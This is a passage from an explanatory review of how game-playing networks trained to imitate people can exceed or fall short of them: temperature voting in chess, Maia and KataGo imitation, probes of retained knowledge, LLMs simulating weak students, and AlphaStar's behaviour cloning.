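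Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at the lowest temperature. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at T = 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The average chance was 37.8 percent for the alternatives and just under 40 percent for the low-temperature moves, a gain of 2.15 percentage points. The gain was small in most positions but more than 5 points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent.

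This pattern fits the way weak players lose games. Zhang and colleagues write that a low-skilled player may play reasonably well until a significant blunder at a key moment. In one of their examples, a queen can capture either a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next turn. As the temperature falls, the model converges on a safe capture of a pawn with check. A sampler that avoids most such blunders becomes much stronger, even if it plays no better in the quiet positions between them.

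### Why the 1500 model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of the model capped at 1500 by a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, which voting can remove, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. To test this, they measured how widely players' moves were spread, using normalised entropy:

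H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) / log₂ n

The entropy H is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when their choices are spread evenly over all n legal moves. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, average entropy was highest for players rated up to 1000, lower for those rated up to 1300, and lowest for those rated up to 1500.

The trend supports the explanation, but entropy doesn't measure whether the most popular move is a good one. If the twelve moves in the trap example are the only legal ones, H is about 0.47. It would be the same if the trap and the best move swapped shares, but the vote would then help instead of hurting. Entropy also rises when players split between equally good moves. Because most positions after about move 16 occur only once, the measurements come from openings, early middlegames and endgames, while many decisive blunders happen in between.

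Maia's predictions show more directly that some errors would remain even if players voted on each move. One is the tempting pawn push to b6, which a model trained on 1300-rated players and sampled at low temperature would play more often than the players do.

A rival explanation is that networks of this size, working from text and without searching ahead, reach their limit at about 1500 whoever they learn from. All three ChessFormers would then end up near that level, and only those trained on weaker players would surpass the players they learned from. Frisoni and colleagues provide some support for this. Their network of the same size, trained on Lichess players of all ratings, scored only 54 percent against one of the two lowest levels of Stockfish. Their rules were harsher, since a single illegal move lost the game, so the result isn't decisive. Training a larger network on the same games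 by players up to 1500 would help to separate the two explanations. If it still failed to surpass those players, the lack of diversity would be the more likely cause.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is only one way a model can outperform its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three, each of which requires something different from the training data. The researchers tested all three with simulated experts who wrote sentences about a network of facts involving fictional people and places.

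Skill denoising refers to the vote among the experts. It requires that they all answer the same questions and that their errors are uncorrelated. In the experiment, each expert knew some of the facts and gave randomly chosen wrong answers for the rest. A language model trained on 100 experts, each right about only 20 percent of the facts, answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

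Skill selection occurs when experts know different things and mostly speak about what they know. It can work even at T = 1, because it doesn't assume that every expert is equally likely to supply an answer. Suppose two chess players each specialize in a different opening, and each finds the best move 60 percent of the time in their own opening and 20 percent of the time in the other, for an average of 40 percent. If each player supplies 90 percent of the recorded positions in their own opening, the network learns to play the best move with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, compared with 0.40 if the players supplied equal shares of each opening.

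For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that surpassing both at T = 1 requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where r_a(x) is the expected reward of expert a on question x and g(a | x) is the probability that a recorded answer to x came from a. On average, the better expert on a question has to be the one who answers it more often. In their experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept mainly to their own subjects.

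Chess probably meets this condition in some positions and violates it in others. Players choose openings they have studied, so many of the recorded positions from an opening come from specialists in it. But players who know about a trap may avoid the positions where it arises. The records of those positions would then come mostly from players who don't know about the trap, which is the opposite of what selection requires.

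Frisoni and colleagues built a form of selection into their program. It contains five networks, each trained on one grandmaster's games, and another component that selects which of them to rely on in the current position. The program scored up to 3 percentage points more against Stockfish than a single network made by averaging the five networks' parameters. They argue that ordinary models trained on everyone's games tend towards average behaviour and suppress rare but effective strategies. A vote has the same drawback, because a brilliant move that one player in twenty would find loses to a decent move that half of them would play.

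Skill generalisation means answering a question that no single expert could answer, by combining what several of them know. The facts must share a structure, and the training data must contain enough examples of combining facts for the model to learn how. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that needed two facts known to different experts. Their model answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing rules. Its accuracy rose above 60 percent when it could name the intermediate fact first. They point out that this extra step turns the task back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each half.

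The ChessFormers must also generalise. In the theory, every player has an opinion about every position, but a middlegame position usually has only one recorded move, which is not enough for a vote. The network has to pool the choices that people made in positions it represents as similar. It learned which positions to treat as similar by predicting moves, so a tactical difference that weak players overlook may have little effect on the pooled result.

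### One Go network at two strengths

A Go experiment shows how much a model's strength depends on the way it picks its moves. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) tested HumanSL, KataGo's network for imitating players of a given rank, against programs of roughly known strength. They set HumanSL to the opponent's rank each time, so a faithful imitation should have won about half the games.

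| Opponent and approximate rank | Wins with top move | Wins with sampling at T = 1 | Wins at an adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go, 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% | 51% at T = 0.83 |
| Pachi, 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% | 49% at T = 0.95 |
| Pachi, 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% | 48% at T = 0.83 |

HumanSL was far too strong for the rank it was imitating when it played its top move, and too weak when it sampled moves from the same learned probabilities. By the Elo formula, its results against the 2 dan opponent amount to a lead of about 550 points with the top move and a deficit of about 195 with sampling. The opponents were programs whose ranks are only approximate, but that doesn't affect the gap between the two methods.

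Hsueh and Ikeda explain the strong results by majority voting. If six players in ten choose a winning move and four choose a losing one, a network that always plays the most popular move will always choose the winning one. Sampling from the network's probabilities would match the average player in that position if the network had learned perfectly how often players choose each move, but no network does. They add that one terrible move often loses a game of Go. If a network places 1 percent of its probability on absurd moves, sampling a hundred moves in a game will produce one of them on average.

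Sampling may also break up plans. Each sampled move in effect comes from a different player of the chosen rank, so the program may start an attack that one kind of player would favour, then move as another kind would and leave the attack unfinished. A real player of that rank also makes mistakes, but usually remembers why they made their previous move.

With the adjusted temperatures in the table, HumanSL scored close to even. Those games also used a correction that favoured moves near the opponent's last one, because people, especially weaker players, tend to reply nearby. The correction raised move-matching accuracy for 16 kyu players from 40.0 to 46.8 percent but had little effect on strength in most match-ups. A model can thus predict people much better without becoming noticeably stronger or weaker.

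Hsueh and Ikeda found no clear rule for which temperature suits which rank. Someone who wants HumanSL to play at a given level has to try different temperatures and check the game results. Even a network given a rank as input doesn't automatically play at that rank.

### How strong are the Maia bots?

Three of the original Maia networks play on Lichess as bots, so they have public ratings. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia plays above the rating range it learned from. They compared the 1100 network to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out. Hsueh and Ikeda infer from the published code that Maia plays its top move, which would mean it picks the move it predicts players at its training level are most likely to choose, much as a committee would by voting.

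The ratings support this for the weaker bots but not for the strongest. In June 2024, Lichess rated the 1100 bot at 1459 in blitz and 1578 in classical games, several hundred points above the players it had learned from. A month earlier, its ratings were 1530 in rapid and 1520 in bullet. The 1500 bot was rated 1694 in rapid, also above its band but by less. But the 1900 bot's blitz rating was only 1644, more than 250 points below the weakest players in its band, and by April 2026 it had risen only to 1686.

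The training bands of the 1100 and 1900 networks are 800 points apart, but in June 2024 the two bots were only 185 points apart in blitz. Voting can explain the weaker bot's rise but not the stronger one's fall, which is most likely because Maia doesn't search ahead. Players rated 1900 check their ideas by calculating, and Jacob and colleagues found that search improved predictions more for such players than for weaker ones. A vote among these players' first instincts can remove some careless errors, but it can't replace the calculation they would have done at the board. The same limit may have held back the ChessFormer capped at 1500.

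Some of the shortfall may come from the way bots get their ratings. Frisoni and colleagues caution that the people who choose to challenge a bot may not be typical players. Also, if a bot always gives the same reply in the same position, anyone who finds a winning line against it can repeat that line. This would lower the ratings of all three bots, though perhaps not equally.

### Agreement without a goal

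A vote picks the players' most common move, which is the better move only where different players make different mistakes. There the model plays as they would have with fewer mistakes, so it partly meets the standard of correction. But it corrects the group's play rather than any individual's. If 50 percent of players in a position would exchange queens and 30 percent would continue an attack, the model exchanges queens. For a player who had spent the last five moves preparing that attack, this replaces the plan instead of improving it.

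Voting works partly because the players wanted to win. People who are trying to win and understand a little of the position choose good moves more often than chance would, while their mistakes are spread across many different moves. Their goal therefore affects which moves are most common in the records, and the vote picks those moves without containing any representation of winning. If the same people had been trying to lose, and their failures had been equally scattered, the same formula would have produced a model that was better at losing.

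Someone with the game records but no knowledge of the rules could not tell which of the two had happened, or whether lowering the temperature had improved the play at all. Zhang and colleagues could measure an improvement because they judged the play using Stockfish and game results. They note that their results show that the model made fewer errors, but give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

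A network trained to imitate players may also represent who is winning. When Zhang and colleagues mapped a ChessFormer's internal activations, positions where the game was nearly decided tended to lie close together, although the model had never been given an evaluation of any position. The temperature formula doesn't use this information directly, because it acts only on the final probabilities, which already combine any such information with the habits of the players the network imitates.

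## Does a model playing like a novice still hold what stronger players know?

Because the way a program picks moves can weaken a network's play, weak play doesn't prove that the network has learned little. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a position to a move. A common tool for this is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether the activations reveal some fact. For activations z₁ to zₙ, the probe answers yes if

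w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b > 0

Training sets the weights w and the constant b using examples with known answers. A formula this simple can't compute much about chess, so if it gives correct results on new positions, the network must already have computed most of the answer, though it may not use that answer to choose a move.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, probed a 50-million-parameter network trained on the text of 16 million Lichess games. The network learned to predict the next character of the game record and was given no board, rules or ratings. A probe could classify the player with White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy. The best probe on an untrained network reached 69.3 percent, so some of the information is easy to extract from the text itself. Training added the rest, presumably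 because estimating the players' strength helps to predict their next move.

To test whether this estimate affects the moves, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a skill vector, v, which a program can add to the activations x during play:

x′ = x + αv

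A positive α moves the activations towards those typical of strong players' games, and a negative α does the opposite. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, the unaltered network scored 69.6 percent. Adding the vector raised the score only to 72.3 percent, and subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9 percent. When each game began with 20 random moves, the unaltered network scored 16.7 percent, and adding the vector raised the score to 43.2 percent.

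Karvonen suggests that the random openings made the network imitate weak players. The network continues a game record in the most likely way, and a record that starts with 20 random moves looks like a game between people who will keep playing badly. The skill vector would then restore ability that the network had but wasn't using. In normal games the vector would have less to restore, because the average player in the training games was rated 1690, above the network's own level.

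The skill probe labelled 99.4 percent of 4,000 randomly opened games as low-skill, which fits this explanation. But the probe could give only two labels and was trained on human games, so it may have been reacting to unusual positions rather than to skill. The improved score is better evidence, because disturbing a network's activations can easily make it play worse but is unlikely to multiply its score by 2.6 unless the network already had the ability to play better.

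### One network at eleven ratings

Karvonen's network had to infer the players' strength, so changing its estimate meant changing either the game or the activations. Maia-2 takes the rating as an input, which allows a cleaner experiment where only the rating changes and the position and the network's weights stay fixed. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used this in *Playing Dumb* to investigate why Maia-2 blunders when it imitates weak players. One hypothesis is that a low rating makes the network represent less of what matters in the position. The other is that the network represents the same facts at every rating, but they influence its choice of move less at low ratings.

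Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but plays the best move from some higher setting upward. They then defined 172 concepts that a short program can check from the board alone. Most of these, 128, concern threats on single squares, such as whether the opponent has a piece on f6 with more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, exposed kings and control of open files.

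Each concept had a separate probe at each of the eleven rating settings, trained on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50 percent. Average accuracy was about 96 percent, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point across the ratings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93 percent accurate when tested at the lowest. The activations therefore change a little with the rating, but they encode the concepts in nearly the same way. This counts against the hypothesis that Maia-2 represents less at low ratings, at least for these concepts.

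The next experiment retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which holds 8.2 percent of the model's parameters and turns the final 1,024 activations into a probability for each move. For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, the researchers retrained a separate copy of this layer to choose the best move at every rating. They froze the rest of the network, so retraining could only change how the layer weighted information already in those activations.

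They also tried to improve Maia-2's moves without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, with only a few of its 16,384 features active at a time. They found the features most closely associated with each concept and amplified them while Maia-2 chose its move. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features. The table gives the share of new positions in which Maia-2's top move was the best one.

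| Rating setting | Unaltered | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining removed most of the difference between the weak and strong settings. It might have worked by fitting some peculiarity of the low-rating activations, so Jiao and colleagues also trained output layers on activations from the highest setting alone. These layers still chose the best move 80.0 percent of the time in the lowest band. Amplifying the concept features recovered less, but it did so without adding any new link between positions and moves, and the probes' accuracy stayed almost the same.

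Jiao and colleagues conclude that the rating mainly changes how the retained knowledge influences the move. They don't claim to have found where in the network this happens. Maia-2's original output layer is the same at every rating and doesn't take the rating as an input, so whatever turns a good move into a blunder must already be in the small differences between the activations that reach that layer.

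### How much the experiment recovers

The choice of positions favours this conclusion. In every one of them, the same network finds the best move at its highest rating setting, so its weights were certain to contain the knowledge, and the experiment could only measure how much of it was still active at lower settings. The study left out positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating, where it may lack the knowledge. Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2 switches to the best move as the rating rises in about 22 percent of positions, and about half of the switches in the new study began with a blunder. If the two samples are similar, the result covers roughly one chess position in nine.

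The concepts also describe the current position. A person can check whether a knight is under attack without working out what happens after it moves, and this is even easier for Maia-2, because its early layers process the board before the rating has any effect. Much of the information about attacks and defences can therefore be computed before the network uses the player's rating. Strong players differ from weak ones partly in how well they calculate several moves ahead, which none of the 172 concepts measures. Jiao and colleagues propose testing planning over several moves next.

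They report that 93.6 percent of the positions contain at least one concept that the low-rating move fails to deal with and the high-rating move handles correctly. The concepts are therefore relevant to the mistakes. But 128 of them cover threats on individual squares, so most serious blunders would involve at least one of them.

An output layer retrained for one concept did worse than Maia-2's original layer on positions chosen for other concepts, except in the lowest rating band. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer draws on knowledge of its own concept instead of learning to play better in general. But each layer may simply have learned to favour certain moves. The researchers kept a position only if the best move dealt with the concept, for example by capturing a poorly defended piece. A layer trained on threats to f6 could therefore gain a lot by favouring captures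 on f6, and it would also do well on the test positions, which had passed the same filter.

Even if each layer does use the knowledge as intended, someone must still choose the right layer for the position. A chess position usually contains several threats, and deciding which of them matters is a large part of playing well. The experiment made that decision in advance, using Stockfish's best move. The 82.8 percent accuracy therefore measures how well Maia-2 can use a fact at a low rating after someone has identified it as important. A player of that strength would also do better with the same hint.

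### What a network trained only on novices might keep

Maia-2 probably retains what strong players know, whichever rating it receives, because the same weights have to predict the moves of players rated below 1100 and above 2000, often in the same kinds of position. The network can do both efficiently by representing the threats once and using the rating to adjust how much they affect its predictions. Nothing in the training rewards erasing a fact at low ratings, as long as the predictions are accurate.

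A network trained only on beginners' games would have no such reason to keep facts that beginners ignore. The original Maia network for 1100-rated players would be a useful comparison because it was trained only on games in that rating band. If probes detected pins and forks in its activations as accurately as in the 1900 network's, beginners' moves alone would be enough to teach those concepts. If the probes were less accurate, some of what Maia-2 retains at low settings would have to come from the stronger players in its training data. In either case, the 1100 network would probably represent basic threats, because beginners often take undefended pieces and a network needs to recognise those pieces to predict their moves.

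Related evidence comes from algebra. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained three language models that could already solve linear equations on worked solutions containing a typical student mistake, such as multiplying only the first term inside a bracket. As the models learned one mistake, they also became worse at problems where it could not arise. Adding one correct solution for every four mistaken ones prevented most of this damage. Models taught ten mistakes together could still solve problems correctly when asked to, and their accuracy rose from 93 to 98 percent.

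Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of mistake helped the models distinguish right from wrong methods. Beginners' chess games resemble the mixed training more than the training on a single mistake, because they contain many kinds of error along with plenty of sound moves. That is some reason to expect a network trained only on novices to hold more chess knowledge than its play suggests. The comparison is loose because the language models had already learned the correct methods, whereas the chess network would start from nothing. Liu and colleagues also measured answers instead of activations, so a model that stopped solving a problem correctly may have kept the method but stopped using it.

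### A solution that the network overrides

A network that imitates no one can also favor the right move partway through its computation and then play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a version of Leela Chess Zero, which takes no player rating as input. They applied the network's output stage to the activations after each of its 15 layers to see which move it would play if it stopped there. In some chess puzzles, the winning move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last. They call these "forgotten puzzles", and 45.6 percent of those they studied ended in checkmate.

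Earlier work had found that Leela represents later moves in a winning sequence while choosing the next one. Sandmann and colleagues repeated those tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles to see whether this look-ahead had failed. Probes could still identify the third move of the winning sequence with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles Leela solved. Cutting a single connection that carries information about the third move back to the first made the winning move less likely. The look-ahead was therefore still working and influencing the output, but not enough to decide the move.

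Most of the forgotten solutions required a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. Its later layers gave more weight to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This is sensible in most games, but it is a disadvantage when forcing mate requires giving up a rook. When the researchers altered the activations so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

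On a general set of puzzles, the altered Leela solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so the alteration did more than bring back solutions Leela had already found. It also made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had previously got right. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a bolder network will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the solutions. The results on the third move matter more here because they concern calculation as well as the state of the board. They show that a chess network can work out part of a winning sequence and still play something else. It remains unclear whether Maia-2 does this when it imitates a beginner, because Leela became cautious by playing against itself, not by copying weak players.

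### Language models in the role of weaker students

Teachers and test designers want to use language models in place of students, which raises the same question of whether a model imitating a weak student still holds knowledge the student lacks. A prompt such as "act as a student who struggles with this subject" changes the role but not the model's weights, much as changing the rating does in Maia-2. But Maia-2 learned from millions of moves by players of each strength, whereas a prompted model has to work out for itself what a weak student would get wrong.

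Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, prompted more than 20 models to play students on medical, English and mathematics tests. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on a mathematics test fell from 92.4 to 91.4 percent when it played a weak student, and GPT-4.1's score on the medical questions rose slightly. The prompts were short and contained no examples of student errors, so the study doesn't rule out that models would imitate weak students better with more guidance.

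Other prompts can have a much larger effect. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025), Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar tested 11 models on 489 questions from a national assessment of American schoolchildren and placed the models on the same scale as the pupils. When asked to answer like an average fourth-grader, o3-mini stayed at the 98th percentile in mathematics. In reading, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from the 98th percentile to the 5th, close to the score for random guessing. No combination of model and prompt matched average pupils across all grades and both subjects.

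The prompt with the largest effect told the model to judge whether an average pupil would answer correctly and, if not, to give the pupil's most likely wrong answer. A model that follows this instruction uses its own knowledge to choose when to answer incorrectly. Its score can fall to any level without any loss of that knowledge, and the score doesn't measure whether its mistakes are ones a pupil would make.

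Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated mistakes last. They told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, and then had a simulated teacher respond in one of three ways. The teacher addressed the misunderstanding behind the answer, addressed a different misunderstanding, or said only that the answer was wrong. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model then switched to the correct answer, the researchers' score is

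F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A student who changes their mind only when the teacher addresses the real problem would score 1. On arithmetic problems, the largest model gave the correct answer 96 percent of the time after relevant feedback, 94 percent after irrelevant feedback and 93 percent after hearing only that it was wrong, for a score of about 0.02. Several models could write a convincing explanation of the student's faulty reasoning but dropped it as soon as the teacher objected.

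The test is somewhat harsh, because the models received the wrong answer without a description of the misunderstanding, and real students sometimes find their own mistake when told they made one. Still, a student with a firm misconception probably wouldn't correct it more than nine times in ten after advice about something else. Do and colleagues conclude that the models revert to solving the problem with their own knowledge. Training one small model on suitable examples raised its score by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems, so the failure isn't inevitable. But the score measures only behaviour, and the trained model may still encode the right answer in its activations and have learned when not to output it.

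In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence paradox" for the underlying difficulty that a broadly capable model has to behave like someone with partial knowledge but cannot "unknow" what it has learned. They recommend that anyone building a simulated student specify what the student knows, where the errors come from and how instruction changes them.

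Maia-2 imitates weak players far more accurately than these models imitate students, but it has the same problem. Its activations encode the threat to a queen even when it predicts that an 1100-rated player will leave the queen to be taken. The player may never have noticed the threat, or may have noticed it and miscalculated the reply. The network learned from the move alone, so the threat's presence in its activations is not evidence that the player saw it.

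### Knowledge that would serve any goal

Within these limits, Maia-2's skill setting changes how well it plays without removing what it knows. Karvonen's network learned a similar setting without being given ratings. Imitation can thus recover something about how well people play that goes beyond a list of their habits. This doesn't show that it recovers what the players were trying to achieve, because the facts that the probes detect are useful whatever the goal. Someone who wants to lose a queen needs to know which squares are under attack just as much as someone who wants to keep it. A strong player who loses on purpose also has knowledge that the moves don't reflect, and a probe for threats would find the same thing in an imitation of that player as in an imitation of an honest beginner.

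In these experiments, the researchers defined what counted as better play. Karvonen used ratings to separate strong games from weak ones, and Jiao and colleagues retrained Maia-2's output layer on moves that Stockfish had judged best. Retraining the same layer on the worst move in each position would be an informative test. If this worked about as well, the activations would be providing knowledge of the board, and the goal would be coming from the training labels.

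Leela has something closer to a goal, a separate output that predicts the result of the game. It learned to make this prediction from the results of its own games, so the goal came from the rules rather than from human moves. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. A network can therefore choose moves that go against its own explicit estimate of who will win.

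## What does imitation capture in StarCraft, where winning takes strategy and speed?

In StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game from Blizzard Entertainment, carrying out a decision takes skill, whereas a chess player who has decided on a move can simply play it. Two players each start with a small base and a few workers. Acting at the same time rather than in turns, they gather minerals and gas, put up buildings that produce an army, and fight until one of them has no buildings left. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, report that people normally take 30 to 300 actions per minute, rising roughly with skill, and that professionals often spike above 500.

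Players also see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. A losing player may have chosen a bad plan, carried out a good one too slowly, or chosen a sensible plan given what they could see. For example, a player who never saw the opponent's aircraft may build tanks that cannot fire upwards, which looks like a blunder to a viewer who knows about the aircraft. *Esports World Model Dataset* (2026) describes StarCraft II records that distinguish what a player could see live from remembered snapshots. Such records would let a researcher check whether the player lacked information before calling a choice a mistake.

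The 2017 study included an early attempt at cloning, using 800,000 games by players of all levels. The networks correctly predicted the type of the player's next action about 38 percent of the time, but the exact point on the screen only about 10 percent of the time. The second figure understates how well they did, because a near miss often has the same effect as the original click. But a program that samples its clicks from imprecise predictions will sometimes send units to the wrong place, so a clone can play clumsily even if it has copied a good plan from good players.

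### A record of what the player built

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) presented AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that eventually reached a higher rating than 99.8 percent of ranked human players. Its training began with behaviour cloning on 971,000 recorded games by players with an MMR above 3500. MMR, Blizzard's counterpart to an Elo rating, runs from roughly 0 to 7000, and about 22 percent of players are above 3500. At each step the network chose what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking again, with about 10²⁶ possible combinations.

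The network's policy is π(a | s, z), where s is everything the player has observed and done so far and z summarizes the player's strategy. The researchers made z from the player's build order, which lists the first 20 buildings and units made, and a record of the units, buildings and upgrades present during the game. They set z to zero in a tenth of the training, so the network also learned to play without it.

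Treating z as the plan and the rest of the policy as execution works fairly well for the opening, since a slow player and a fast one can follow the same build order. It works less well later, because z records what players built, which may differ from what they meant to build. If someone plans an air force but loses before the first aircraft is ready, z contains no aircraft. If someone changes plan after scouting, z mixes the two plans. z also contains some information about competence, because players who survive longer and earn more can build more kinds of things.

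AlphaStar's second training stage separated plan from execution more cleanly. The agents played one another, receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In some games they were also rewarded for staying close to a z taken from a human game, so the plan could stay roughly fixed while the execution improved. The researchers also set z to hand-picked strategies, such as building flying units early, and trained test opponents to carry them out. The plan therefore came from a game record or from the researchers, while the rules set the aim of winning.

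Human games still contributed a great deal. In a reduced version of the experiment, agents that learned only from winning and losing reached an internal Elo rating of 149, while an agent that only imitated human games reached 936. The full method scored 1540, or 1400 without z. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent learning by trial and error is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. Training an agent only to win can therefore produce a far weaker player than training it to copy people.

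Copying had limits too. After cloning, the researchers fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on 16,000 wins by players above 6200 MMR. This raised its win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87 to 96 percent in one type of match-up. On Blizzard's public ladder, however, the fine-tuned agents averaged only 3,699 MMR over 30 games for each of the game's three races. That is better than 84 percent of players, but about 2,500 points below the players whose wins they had copied in fine-tuning. The researchers had capped how fast the agents could act, but found that the cap did not affect the cloned agent's performance. The ratings support DeepMind's (2019) use of "basic" when it wrote that imitation had taught an earlier version "the basic micro and macro-strategies" of ladder players. "Micro" is the control of units in battle and "macro" is the running of the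 economy.

### The same execution with different plans

A scripted program can handle the execution, leaving the network to decide only what to build next. Justesen, González Duque and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations*, trained networks for this role on 7,777 human games. A network trained only to imitate won 41 of 100 games against an easy built-in opponent. A second network also received two numbers that summarised the mix of units each player had built. It won 76 games when these numbers were set to match players who massed marines, the basic infantry, and 47, 27 and 16 when they were set to match three other styles.

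The two networks predicted human choices almost equally well, at 48.1 and 48.2 percent. The extra input numbers therefore barely changed prediction accuracy, even though they could change the result from 16 wins to 76. This is probably because the current situation in a human game already shows which units the player has been building, so the numbers add little to the prediction. When the network plays its own game from the start, the same numbers steer it towards one army or another.

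Justesen and colleagues write that they consider behaviours, not goals. Their results also don't show that massing marines is the best plan. They describe their scripted program as very simplistic, with several flaws, and such a program may do better with a rush of basic infantry than with an army that needs careful handling. A weak human player may choose a crude plan for the same reason. If so, replacing it with a professional's plan would be a poor correction, because the player could not carry it out.

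*TacticCraft* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tried to add plans to an agent that already executed well. The researchers left DI-Star, a strong open-source agent, unchanged and attached small networks that take a tactic as an input. They defined eight tactics with help from expert players, and two language models used these to label build orders from players above 4800 MMR. Early in training, four versions won between 81 and 89 percent of games against the game's highest difficulty level. After seven times as much training, the three versions they tested won 14 to 18 percent.

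Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents specialised in particular tactics and became weaker overall as a result. If so, plan and execution are hard to separate, because skill at handling one kind of army may not carry over to another. The training may also have damaged the agent in some simpler way. The objective they give only penalises departures from DI-Star's original behaviour, so it doesn't explain how the agents learned tactics or why they got worse. The choice of tactic did matter. One version won 27 percent of its games midway through training, but 73 percent when the researchers asked for a particular blend of two tactics.

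### Many games or strong players

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested how well agents could play after training only on recorded games. The data contained 2.8 million episodes from players above 3500 MMR, where an episode is one player's side of a game. The table shows how often clones trained on different parts of this data beat the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

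| Main training data | Episodes | Fine-tuning data | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players above 3500 | 2,776,466 | None | 84% |
| Players above 6000 | 64,894 | None | 65% |
| Players above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | None | 51% |
| All players above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 21,836 wins by players above 6200 | 89% |

Mathieu and colleagues attribute the expert clone's worse results in the first three rows to its smaller number of episodes, since the games of players above 6000 make up only 2.3 percent of the data. They found that a clone trained on a tenth of all episodes, about 280,000, did almost as well as one trained on everything, but that performance fell significantly with fewer. The expert set contains 64,894 episodes, less than a quarter of that tenth. A fair test of whether ordinary players' games are better to imitate than experts' would compare the expert clone with one trained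 on the same number of episodes from the whole range of ratings.

The variety of the training games may matter as well as their number. A model trained by imitation makes mistakes that experts avoid, and then has to play on from positions that are rare in expert games. Games that experts won probably contain even fewer examples of how to defend a collapsing base, while ordinary players' games contain many.

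Fine-tuning avoids part of this problem, because the network first learns from every kind of situation and then shifts towards what strong players do. The improvement from 84 to 89 percent could come from the players' ratings, the restriction to wins or the extra training, since all three changed together. The researchers also trained only one model for each setting, so a difference of a few points may be partly due to chance.

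### A rating as input, and a result as input

All these clones were conditioned on player skill, measured by MMR, and the researchers set this input to its maximum during games so that the agent would play its best. Because they didn't vary the input during games, we can't tell from the win rates how much it changed the agent's play. Fine-tuning on strong players' wins still helped, which suggests that the maximum setting had not brought out everything the network could learn from those players.

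The researchers also trained a clone that received the result of each game as an input. During play they set this input to a win, hoping the clone would act as winners do. They noticed no difference and concluded that the agent seemed to ignore the input.

One reason they give is that opponents are unpredictable, so a player can make a poor decision and still win because the opponent makes a worse one. The other is that a model of this kind can't combine the good opening of one lost game with the good ending of another. The result of a game is also a weak predictor of what a player will do next, because an average episode contains about 1,250 recorded actions but only one result, and matchmaking pairs players of similar strength, so either player could usually have won. A network that learns only to predict actions therefore gains little from using the result.

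A rating also summarizes wins and losses, but over many games, so much of the luck cancels out. It also makes players from different games comparable. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a game between two professionals. If the input records only who won, the weak winner is marked as a better player to copy than the losing professional.

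### Is the clone a smoothed player?

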